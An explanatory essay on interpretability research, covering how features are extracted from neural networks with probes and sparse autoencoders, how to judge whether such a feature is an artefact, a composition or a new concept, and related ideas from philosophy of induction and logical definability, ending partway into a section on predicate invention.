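# When a feature extracted from a model counts as a new concept

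## Features, concepts and the possible verdicts

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind current language models, image classifiers and game-playing programs. Much of this work extracts features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that are stronger on some inputs than on others. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. Some features are easy to name, such as "Arabic text" or "the Byzantine Empire", but others are not. An unnamed feature may represent a mixture of familiar things that nobody had put together in a phrase, something people had overlooked but could learn to recognise, or something that will make little sense until the relevant science advances. It may also represent nothing and be only a by-product of the extraction method.

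Telling these cases apart is difficult, partly because the literature uses "feature", "concept" and "new" in several senses.

### How researchers extract a feature

A network converts each input into lists of numbers called activations. A language model produces one list at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A list *h* with *d* entries is a point in a space of *d* dimensions.

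A single entry of the list, a neuron, is usually hard to interpret because it often responds strongly to several things that have no apparent connection. The favoured explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap slightly (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). Researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space. The projection of *h* onto a direction *φ* measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present in that activation. Some features seem not to be directions, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

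One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe on labelled examples. For "happy sentiment", a researcher collects texts with and without the property, records their activations *h*, and fits a formula *w·h + b* that separates the two groups. The fitted *w* is the direction. A probe that works well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

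A more basic limitation of probes for discovering new concepts is that nobody can label examples of a concept they do not have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, even though the program learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. But the researchers already had each of those concepts before they used probes to look for it.

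A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a small number of active parts. Its encoder *E* turns *h* into a list *z*, usually much longer than *h* and almost entirely zeros. Its decoder *D* turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*. Training adjusts both so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of data:

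‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁, where *z* = *E*(*h*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity by adding up the sizes of the entries of *z*. A larger *λ* makes *z* sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries. Each position in *z* is a unit, and every unit is a candidate feature. In the standard design, the decoder pairs each unit with one direction in the activation space, so *h* is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

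To name a unit after it has been extracted, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active, proposes a description, and scores how well the description predicts the unit's activity on other texts. A low score may mean that the unit tracks something that has no good description, that the describer did a poor job, or that there is nothing to describe.

The two methods suit different jobs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on autoencoder units did no better than classifiers fitted directly to the model's activations. Peng and colleagues accept this result but argue that it concerns only tasks where the concept is an input, specified by the researcher beforehand. When the concept is meant to be the output, as when someone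 asks which properties of a headline predict clicks, there is no specified concept to fit a probe to, but an autoencoder can at least supply a list of candidates. That seems right as far as it goes, but nothing in the formula above refers to concepts. Training rewards economical reconstruction, so each unit has to be checked separately to see whether it corresponds to anything a person could grasp.

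### Features and concepts

A feature is something in a network, while a concept, in the ordinary sense, is something a person or a scientific community can apply to cases, reason with and pass on. Someone who has the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks of birds they have never seen, infer what those birds eat, and teach a child to do the same. Some of the concepts people have match no feature of a given network, which may also have features that no one has a concept for.

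Published definitions of "concept" differ on how much of this they require, and the differences affect what can count as a discovery. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". The information must help with some task to be "knowledge", and must be minimal, with anything irrelevant removed, to be a "unit". They test this by transfer. A concept passes if a second agent, human or machine, learns it from examples and then does better on cases it has not seen. They give the beak as an example and apply the definition mainly to chess positions.

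Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that one can identify across different instances or contexts. It need not have a natural human description, so human interpretability is a property that only some concepts have. "Financial institution" qualifies because it is the same piece of information in every context, even though the word "bank" sometimes means the side of a river. A pattern that only a machine uses could qualify on the same terms. Yet the survey introduces "feature" as a word for representations that correspond to a *human-interpretable* concept. That usage rules out features for concepts no human can interpret, which is awkward because the definition of "concept" was designed to leave room for them. The wider sense of "feature" avoids the problem because it covers any pattern of activity, regardless of what,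 if anything, the pattern corresponds to.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, uses a looser definition, in which each neuron's concept is the semantic information the neuron captures in order to activate. This definition also does not require humans to understand the concept. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, uses a more demanding one, the standard account from cognitive science. On that account, a concept is a mental representation that lets people categorise, generalise and communicate, and that stays stable across encounters and individuals. Shani concludes that the features researchers currently extract fall far short of this standard.

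If every neuron has its concept by definition, asking whether something is a concept is pointless because the answer is always yes. A definition that requires a concept to be already stable across individuals excludes anything newly found in a machine, however useful it turns out to be. Peng and colleagues face a milder version of this problem because they identify concepts through natural-language descriptions, so a feature that nobody can yet describe has no corresponding concept. The definitions between these extremes are more helpful and fit together reasonably well. Reusability across contexts, the criterion Barez and colleagues use, is a sensible condition for treating a feature as a candidate concept. If the candidate is then transferred to a learner, which is Schut and colleagues' criterion, that is good evidence that it has become a concept somebody else can use.

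### New to whom?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture two overlapping sets, the concepts humans have (*H*) and those machines have (*M*). The interesting region is *M* − *H*, the concepts machines have and humans lack. Schut and colleagues use the same picture, and *Concept frustration* (2026) similarly divides the concepts relevant to a prediction into a known set and an unknown one. These divisions are not well defined until someone says what is in *H*. Humans do not all have the same concepts. Those of a chess grandmaster, a pathologist and a ten-year-old differ a great deal, as do those of physicists in 1840 and today. A claim of novelty therefore needs a baseline vocabulary, a stated set of concepts held by a stated group at a stated date.

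Whether a unit looks like a new concept can depend on which concepts the baseline contains, as an experiment on spelling shows. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares autoencoder units with the 26 classes of tokens that begin with a given letter. Across 36 autoencoders, the unit assigned to a letter approximately matched the letter's class in only 5% of cases. Most often (55%), the unit covered nearly all of the class but was 2.7 times as large, tracking something like "the letter near the start". Such a unit looks like an unfamiliar category if the baseline contains only first letters. If the baseline also contains "this letter is among the first two", the same unit often fits that concept, although the paper notes that the fit is partly automatic.

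People who call a feature new may be making any of three claims, and they are very unequal in strength.

The weakest verdict is that the concept was new to a particular expert. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer beforehand. A researcher who discovers that surprise predicts clicks on headlines has learned something about headlines, but may have learned nothing about what surprise is.

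A stronger claim is that the feature is new to the written record. Schut and colleagues make a version of this claim when they measure novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games. A record can be inspected, which is an advantage over asking experts what they know. But it is incomplete, since players may understand ideas that seldom appear on the board. A search can also miss an idea recorded under another name.

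The strongest claim, that no possible human description would capture the feature, has very little support. Hewitt and colleagues argue for inventing new words for machine concepts, but they grant that existing language may be able to describe any concept, if only in a long and cumbersome way. They argue that new words are more convenient. Without the word "house", people could still describe houses, but they would have to do it every time, and they could not build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from the word. Schut and colleagues go slightly further, arguing that a truly novel concept may need a new term because words are tied to ideas people already have, so any description will resemble existing concepts. This still leaves open whether people could explain the new term once they had it. It is hard to see what evidence could establish the strongest claim, since a failure to describe something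 so far may only reflect the limits of those who tried.

### Four verdicts

Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active on photographs of red birds on snow and on nothing else. English has no single word for this, but anyone who knows "red", "bird" and "snow" can apply the phrase correctly at the first attempt. The verdict is *composition*, meaning that the feature is a short combination of concepts in the baseline vocabulary. The combination must be short because any finite set of photographs can be described by listing them, so some description always exists if its length is unlimited.

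A *describable new concept* is something that nobody in the baseline group had singled out but that existing words and examples can convey. A typical case is a tissue pattern on a microscope slide that pathologists had never treated as a category but can recognise reliably after a description and a few pictures.

To apply or explain a *theory-requiring category* correctly, people need more than words and examples; they need laws that they do not yet have. An example would be a unit that tracked entropy in a network trained on measurements of steam engines from before 1850. Physicists of the time could measure heat and temperature, but they had no law that gave them a reason to single out entropy from the other quantities they could have calculated from the same readings.

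The remaining verdict is *artefact*, which means that the feature comes from the extraction method or the dataset and corresponds to nothing stable in the model or the world. Researchers usually suspect this when a unit disappears after they retrain the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) twice trained an autoencoder of about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, changing only the random starting values. The two runs shared just 30% of their units. But a unit that disappears is not necessarily an artefact. In a smaller model, one of the units without a counterpart had a clear and accurate description, abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found that unstable units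 tend to lie within regions of the activation space that do reappear from run to run, so each run may be dividing the same regions differently.

Whether a feature counts as composition, describable novelty or dependence on theory varies with the baseline. Explaining entropy in 1840 would have required a new law, but a student can now look up its definition. The red birds would need further explanation for a community that had never seen snow.

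The verdict determines what to do next. If a feature is a composition, the next step is a better search of what people already know, and perhaps a better automatic describer. Announcing it as a discovery would be a mistake. If it is a describable new concept, it needs a name and a good set of examples so that people can start using it. If it is a theory-requiring category, it needs research, possibly a great deal, because with only a name and examples, people could repeat the label but not apply it beyond the examples they had seen.

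Wrongly concluding that a feature is just a familiar concept also does harm. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues accept that this is not a bad label at first glance, but they worry that a familiar name discourages people from asking how the model's version of the concept differs from the human one. They would mark the model's version as a separate word until someone has checked.

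An artefact calls only for a change of method or data, not for any of these responses. "Artefact" is also the only verdict that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary, so researchers can test for it before they choose a baseline.

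## Ruling out features that are not concepts at all

Even a unit that represents nothing is most active on some texts, and a language model asked to describe those texts will usually give a plausible answer. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents a concept. Researchers have better checks, most of which they can run before deciding what the unit means.

### Retraining the extractor

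The simplest check is to retrain the autoencoder with a new random seed, which changes its starting values, and see whether the same unit appears again, as Paulo and Belrose did. Units come in no particular order, so unit 500 in one run need not correspond to unit 500 in the next. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, pairs each unit with one in the other run so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two units' directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Each unit has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose called a unit shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

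By this standard, two autoencoders of about 32,000 units, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their units. Across nine runs, about 35% of units appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty were more repeatable than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* largest entries.

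Gerasimov and colleagues turned the check into a score for each unit. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A unit's score was the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a unit whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The average was about 0.75, but most units scored close to 1 or close to 0, with more of them close to 1. The average is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the model and dictionary size were different and the criterion did not use the encoder. Such experiments don't give a general "percentage of real features", so a claim about a particular unit needs that unit's own score.

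A low stability score usually suggests that a feature is not a concept. In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable units mostly tracked fragments of spelling, capitals and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable units. GPT-5 classified units as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone, with an accuracy of 0.88.

Still, the test can reject real concepts and accept spurious ones. Unstable units were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a concept that people have overlooked might well be rare too. The regions where unstable units lie also tend to reappear. A classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to pick out the unstable directions in one run did almost as well on the directions from another. Spurious features can also reappear consistently. Paulo and Belrose learned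 that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, so earlier findings of agreement between them were probably due in part to the shared seed. A quirk of the dataset will likewise reappear as long as everyone trains on the same dataset.

### Fidelity, separability and uniqueness

Counting how often units recur does not explain why they should recur. Some recent theoretical work proposes what properties a basic unit of a network's activity must have, and when only one set of these units is correct.

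Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two criteria. Fidelity is how well the units rebuild the original activations:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared reconstruction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always giving the average activation scores 0. The other criterion, called stability, measures whether the units in a single dictionary can be told apart. "Separability" is a less confusing name, since the criterion has nothing to do with retraining. If two combinations of units produce the same activation, there is no definite answer about which one is present, and so no definite meaning to assign.

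Hu and colleagues prove that units remain distinguishable when *μ* < 1/(2*K* − 1), where *K* is the largest number of units active at once and *μ* is the largest overlap between any two units, adjusted for how the activations are distributed. With 50 units active at once, no two can overlap by more than about 0.01. Real dictionaries nearly always contain a few pairs that exceed this limit, so the score is the highest quantile of overlap and activity at which the inequality still holds, and the ideal score is 1.

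On Wikipedia text and the language model Gemma 2 2B, a TopK autoencoder scored 0.89 for fidelity but only 0.39 for separability. Hu and colleagues favour a design in which a unit becomes active only beyond a learned positive or negative threshold. It scored 0.97 for fidelity and above 0.99 for separability. A low score on either measure can help rule out a dictionary, but a high score isn't enough to validate one. A network's individual neurons have essentially perfect fidelity because they are the activations, yet researchers found them too muddled to interpret. A dictionary could also have well-separated units but learn different ones the next time it is trained.

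*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) shows why that can happen with a small example. Suppose that activations take only two forms, *u* and *v*, each half of the time. One account has two equally common concepts, *c* and *d*, where *c* always produces *u* and *d* always produces *v*. Another has a concept *a*, present three-quarters of the time, that produces *u* in two-thirds of cases and *v* in the rest, and a concept *b*, present the remaining quarter of the time, that always produces *v*. The second account also yields *u* half of the time, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so more data of the same kind will never show which account is right. Yet the accounts interpret *v* differently. Under the first, *d* must be present, while under the second, *a* and *b* are equally likely.

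An assumption about how concepts are distributed, or how they give rise to activations, can settle which features are concepts. Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem for working out which assumptions leave only one answer, apart from relabelling. Every type of autoencoder relies on some such assumption, usually an unstated one.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list of "atoms", and that the inputs include enough varied examples of every combination. It follows that the list is unique in a strong sense. Any shorter list that still describes everything exactly needs at least twice as many features for some inputs. They compare this to building a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need to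 add a word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone. Having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" avoids the need for that extra word.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also prove that, under suitable conditions, autoencoders of increasing size recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. If that is right, two autoencoders may disagree only because one is larger or was trained on different text. The researchers tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features from autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 units. Between pairs trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. These results give some support to the view that extraction can find something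 real, but they do not show that every recurring feature is an atom. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg themselves note that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

Training can fail to find the atoms even when they exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four autoencoder designs on them. When all the directions were equally common, three designs reached a fidelity of about 0.67 but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, which seems more realistic, all four designs reached 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. The directions they found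 were almost all among the most common.

This result makes it hard to judge quality by a single measure. TopK did best at finding the true features in artificial data, but it is the less repeatable design in Paulo and Belrose's experiments and scores poorly for separability. Extraction is also worst at finding rare features, which matters for novelty because an overlooked concept seems most likely to be among them.

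### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so if an extractor finds thousands of interpretable features in one, they don't reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the Pythia language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained model, the model before any training, and the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread as the trained weights. As another control, they fed the trained model pure noise, so that no word had a consistent representation.

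To score each unit's description, they showed a language model examples with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the description, whether the unit was active on those tokens. Units from the noise control scored near chance. Units from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, at least in the larger models. In the smallest model, units from the trained network scored more clearly above those from the random one.

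The most likely explanation is that text itself has a lot of structure. A given word appears rarely, and even a random network gives it a consistent, if arbitrary, pattern of activity that an autoencoder can pick out. The resulting unit is active only on, say, "lion", and "the word *lion*" describes it very well. The unit does track something in the world, but it is not evidence that the network has learned anything, let alone something people have not.

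Token entropy did separate trained networks from random ones. It is zero if a unit is active on only one token, and rises as the unit's activity spreads over more distinct tokens. In trained networks it increased from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. But it was also consistently high in the noise control, where the descriptions were useless, so a wide spread isn't enough to show that a unit represents a concept. A candidate for a new concept should also have a description, or some other predictor of its activity, that works on new text.

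Korznikov and colleagues instead built a baseline by altering the extractor. They trained autoencoders on real language models while holding one part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. Scores were only slightly lower than with full training, at 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single units matched known properties such as sentiment. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than the scores suggest, because the other part of each autoencoder was free to learn. In the version where the decoder directions could move a little, they could turn by up to 37 degrees. Even a unit with a random decoder direction may have learned when to be active. Still, the result shows that a good average score for a dictionary is little evidence that its directions are the network's own.

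### Removing and amplifying a feature

Recurrence and a good description don't show that the network uses a feature. To test this, researchers set the unit's entry to zero, put the altered reconstruction into the network in place of the original activation, and let the computation continue. They can also amplify the feature by adding more of its direction. They then measure how the output changes, often through next-token loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the token that actually comes next.

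Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable units from GPT-2, taking four unstable units for every stable one because unstable units are active less often. The loss rose much more when they removed the stable units, so individual unstable units seem to matter little to the model's predictions. But this result is an average over groups, and a single unit could still have a large effect on the few tokens where it is active. Measuring the effect on those tokens makes more sense for a candidate concept.

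These experiments need controls as well. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a network, so the fair comparison is with a push of the same size in a random direction. Removing a unit may have no effect only because other units carry the same information. Korznikov and colleagues also scored how precisely researchers could edit a model's output through the units in the experiments with partly random autoencoders. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So being able to change the output through a unit doesn't guarantee that the unit is one of the parts that make up the network's own activity.

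A convincing intervention shows that a network relies on a feature. But networks can rely on accidents of their training data, so whether the feature holds elsewhere is a separate question, one that philosophers took up earlier.

### Grue, and features that people cannot see

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that fitting all the evidence so far is not enough to justify a generalization. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) defines something as grue if it is green before a certain time *t* or blue after it. If *t* is the start of 2050, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds will be green in 2051, and the second implies that they will be blue. Nobody would expect them to be blue.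 Goodman called predicates like "green", which people can safely extend to new cases, *projectible*.

It turned out to be hard to say what makes a predicate projectible. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't rule it out, because "green" can be defined with a date too. Let "bleen" mean blue before *t* or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that the only thing in favour of "green" is its long use in successful predictions, which might be a historical accident. W. V. Quine replied that it was no accident, because evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust the concepts they find natural but, as Buckner points out, no reason to think that unnatural ones must fail.

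The same difficulty arises with any extracted feature, because the data that produced it are finite. For example, the unit from the previous section is active on red birds on snow. If every white background in the photographs is snow, "red bird on snow" and "red bird on white" fit the unit equally well. Holding back some of the photographs for a later test will not help, because their white backgrounds are all snow too. A projection test therefore needs cases from a different source or a later date to which only one of the descriptions applies, such as a red bird against a white wall.

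An experiment on image classifiers made the puzzle more than a philosopher's worry. It concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Many researchers had taken these errors for the result of fitting noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the classifiers were responding to real patterns. They use "feature" for a measurable property of the image, so a feature is any function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. With a label *y* of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

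E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

A useful feature is "robust" if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each image, and "non-robust" otherwise.

To test whether such features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues took labelled photographs and picked a new label for each, in one version at random. They altered each photograph very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it the new label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the labels in the resulting collection look wrong, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. The invisible alterations were the only useful link between picture and label. Yet a new classifier trained on this collection labelled unaltered photographs with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore contain features that also occur in real pictures of cats and frogs.

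*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that classifiers trained on non-robust features work on normal images, but it also distinguishes "adversarial bugs", examples that fool a classifier without using such features. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such examples. It is also unclear how alien the patterns are. Buckner describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at several kinds of adversarial images and, for most of them, guessed the machine's label at a rate well above chance.

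Some features predict well even though most people cannot see them. Buckner argues that this leaves open what they are. He adds artefacts to the usual division of patterns into noise, which does not predict, and signal, which is a real property of the thing. His examples show that artefacts can be useful. A lens flare in a photograph shows the viewer where the light was coming from, though nothing in the scene looked like the flare. In signal processing, engineers approximate a curve by adding up waves, and the sum overshoots wherever the curve jumps. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, never quite goes away with any finite number of waves. It marks the position of the jump very well but gives the wrong height for it.

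Buckner's artefacts differ a little from units that track nothing, because a lens flare does carry information about the scene, though it would be a mistake to take the flare for an object in it. He also points out that many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. An unfamiliar feature from a network could be like the flare or like these contrasts, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on ordinary test data.

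Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a feature is an artefact. Researchers can work out which choices in a network's design produce which oddities, as they have already done for the checkerboard patterns in some generated images. They can try several methods on the same data, because an artefact of one method is unlikely to turn up in all of them. And they can intervene on the world as well as on the network. If a network predicts how proteins fold from some inscrutable pattern, and chemists can use that pattern to make a protein fold as they wish, it is hard to keep calling the pattern an artefact. Buckner does not require this last test, since some sciences cannot intervene on what they study. He also thinks that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose of the inquiry, which seems right, since someone who only wants to find the lamp has no reason to remove the flare.

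### Whether the tests avoid interpretation

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects more generally that saying a network has learned a certain concept already requires human interpretation. His example is a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. One of its neurons is most active on the parts of images that show aeroplanes, and researchers reported that the network had learned the concept "airplane" without being taught it. Räz replies that the neuron may instead respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

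Researchers only ever have part of a concept's extension (the things it applies to), such as some images or texts, and many meanings fit any such part. If a program chooses the best label from a fixed list, the right one may not be on the list, which philosophers call the "bad lot" problem. People who look at the images are not limited to a list, but they face the ambiguity again, because the same patch of an image is a plane, a tube and a piece of metal. The objection applies to claims of novelty as much as to familiar labels, since judging that "none of our concepts fits" also depends on a list of concepts.

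Much of the testing described above avoids this objection. Retraining, comparing directions and removing a unit all involve choices, such as where to set the threshold for a match, but none requires anyone to say what the unit means. These tests can show that the network contains something to interpret. The objection partly applies to the random-network baseline, because the scores it compares are usually scores for descriptions. It applies most strongly to projection, because to find a picture on which two readings disagree, someone must have thought of both, and the correct reading may be a third.

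Räz accepts that the problem can be reduced. If several methods with different weaknesses all point to the same concept, researchers can be more confident in it, though the methods could still share a flaw. He also suggests artificial datasets whose makers label the parts and textures as well as the final classes, so that they know what there is to find. Such datasets would help with concepts people already have, but nobody can label a concept that people lack. For those concepts, researchers can only keep looking for cases that would prove their current interpretation wrong.

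## What logic says about defining a new term and about needing one

A feature that passes the checks for artefacts may still add nothing to the baseline vocabulary. Logicians have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the old vocabulary is a fixed list of terms and all claims are in a precise language. Their results separate two easily confused questions, whether the old terms can define the new one and whether anybody needs the new one.

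### Explicit definition

An explicit definition is a formula in the old vocabulary that is true of exactly the cases to which the new term applies. If *R* is a new term for red birds on snow, its definition is

*R*(*x*) ↔ Red(*x*) ∧ Bird(*x*) ∧ OnSnow(*x*)

where ∧ means "and" and ↔ means "if and only if". A term *H* that relates *n* things has a definition of the form

*H*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ↔ *φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

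where the formula *φ* contains only old terms and introduces no unexplained variables of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) shows why the condition on variables matters. Suppose someone defines *G*(*x*) as "*x* is greater than *y* and less than 10". If *y* is 4, then 5 is a *G*, but if *y* is 6, then 5 is not a *G*, so the attempted definition leads to a contradiction.

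Adding an explicit definition to a theory produces what logicians call an extension by definition. On the traditional account, every definition must meet two requirements. It must be conservative, meaning that adding it makes no new statements in the old vocabulary provable. It must also make the new term eliminable, meaning that every sentence with the term is equivalent to some sentence without it.

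In symbols, let *T* be a theory in the old language *L*, and let *T*⁺ be the same theory with the definition added, in the larger language *L*⁺. "*T* ⊢ *A*" means that *A* is provable from *T*. The requirements are then:

- Conservativeness: for every sentence *A* of *L*, if *T*⁺ ⊢ *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*.
- Eliminability: for every sentence *B* of *L*⁺, there is a sentence *A* of *L* such that *T*⁺ ⊢ *B* ↔ *A*.

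An addition can meet one requirement and not the other. Suppose someone introduces the word "zorp" and says only that every zorp is a bird. Nothing new about birds follows, since there might be no zorps, so the addition is conservative. But nobody can translate "this robin is a zorp" into the old vocabulary, so the word is not eliminable. Now suppose someone defines zorps as red birds on snow and adds that all zorps are cardinals. The word is eliminable, but the theory now implies that all red birds on snow are cardinals, which is a claim about birds that needs evidence.

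Names for features can add claims in the same way. Calling a unit "early sign of disease" picks out the microscope slides on which it is active and also implies something about what will happen to the patients.

Whether a definition meets the two requirements depends on the starting language and theory. Similarly, whether a feature is new can depend on the baseline used for comparison.

### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

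In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to prove that a theory does not define one of its terms. The proof needs two situations that both fit the theory and agree on every other term but differ on that one. For example, the theory that every zorp is a bird does not define "zorp". Two worlds could have exactly the same birds, with a certain robin being a zorp in one world but not in the other, and both would fit the theory. If the theory implied a definition, the facts about birds would settle which of them were zorps, and the worlds could not differ in this way. Neither world has to be real, as long as both are consistent with the theory.

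If there is no such pair, the old facts settle the new term in every situation. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that, in first-order logic, the old language must then contain an explicit definition of the term. First-order logic is the standard logic, in which one can generalise about things but not about their properties. The theorem fails in second-order logic, which allows generalisations about properties, and it also fails if one considers only finite situations. It does not guarantee that the definition will be short.

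Padoa's idea carries over to data. Let *c*(*x*) be the list of values that the known concepts take on an input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of the feature. Suppose that two inputs satisfy

*c*(*x*) = *c*(*x*′) but *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′)

A feature is not a function of a set of concepts if even one pair of inputs has the same value for every concept in the set but different values for the feature. Any function of those concepts would give both inputs the same value.

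Suppose a unit, like those in the spelling experiment, is active on words that have *a* as their first or second letter, and the baseline covers only first letters. "Band" and "bend" agree on every baseline concept, but the unit is active only on "band", so it is not a function of first letters. If the baseline also covers second letters, this proof fails because the two words differ on a baseline concept.

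A pair of this kind shows that the list of concepts is incomplete, which is much weaker than showing that the feature is new to people. The missing concept may be one that everyone has but nobody thought to label. The labels may also be too coarse, as when two birds of different shades are both labeled "red", or they may be wrong. Since activations are numbers that almost always differ a little, researchers also have to decide how large a difference counts.

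Failing to find two inputs that agree on every existing concept but differ on the feature is also hard to interpret. If a finite dataset contains no such pair, a table of the feature's value for each combination of concepts defines the feature perfectly on that dataset. But 30 yes/no concepts have more than a billion possible combinations, and a million inputs can cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. If few inputs agree on all 30 concepts, the test had little chance of finding a pair, and the table mostly records individual inputs and has no values for new combinations.

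### Why the definition has to be short

Even a definition that works for every possible input may be uninformative. Four yes/no concepts have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers. A feature can be on or off for each combination independently, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible features. Each can be defined explicitly by listing the combinations for which it is on and joining them with "or". With five concepts, the number rises to 2³², more than four billion. If "composition" meant only that a definition exists, any feature that depended only on the four concepts would be a composition, however arbitrary its pattern.

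If phrases must be short, learning whether one fits the feature is informative. Suppose that researchers accept only phrases that use one or more of the four concepts or their negations, joined with "and", such as "red and bird and not on snow". Each concept can appear, appear with "not", or be left out, which gives 3⁴ − 1 = 80 phrases after excluding the case where all four are left out. If the feature's on or off value were chosen at random for each of the 16 combinations of concepts being present or absent, the chance that one of these phrases would fit it exactly would be about 1 in 800. A fit would therefore be some evidence that the phrase describes the feature rather than matching it by chance.

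The length of a definition also depends on which ways of combining concepts are available. "An odd number of the four are present" is a short phrase in English, but written out case by case using only "and", "or" and "not", it takes eight clauses, each mentioning all four concepts. Researchers therefore have to fix both the concepts and the permitted ways of combining them before looking at the feature. Otherwise, they can always find a language in which it looks simple. Logic does not determine where to set the limit. A short definition also does not make something a sensible category, since "grue" has one.

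### When a learner needs a new term

Definitions deal with terms already introduced. The question of when to introduce a new one comes up in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning. A program in this field receives positive examples, negative examples and background facts, and looks for general rules that imply the positive examples but not the negative ones. It writes the rules with predicates, which are words for properties or relations, such as "is female" or "is a parent of". Predicate invention means introducing a predicate that appears in neither the examples nor the background facts.

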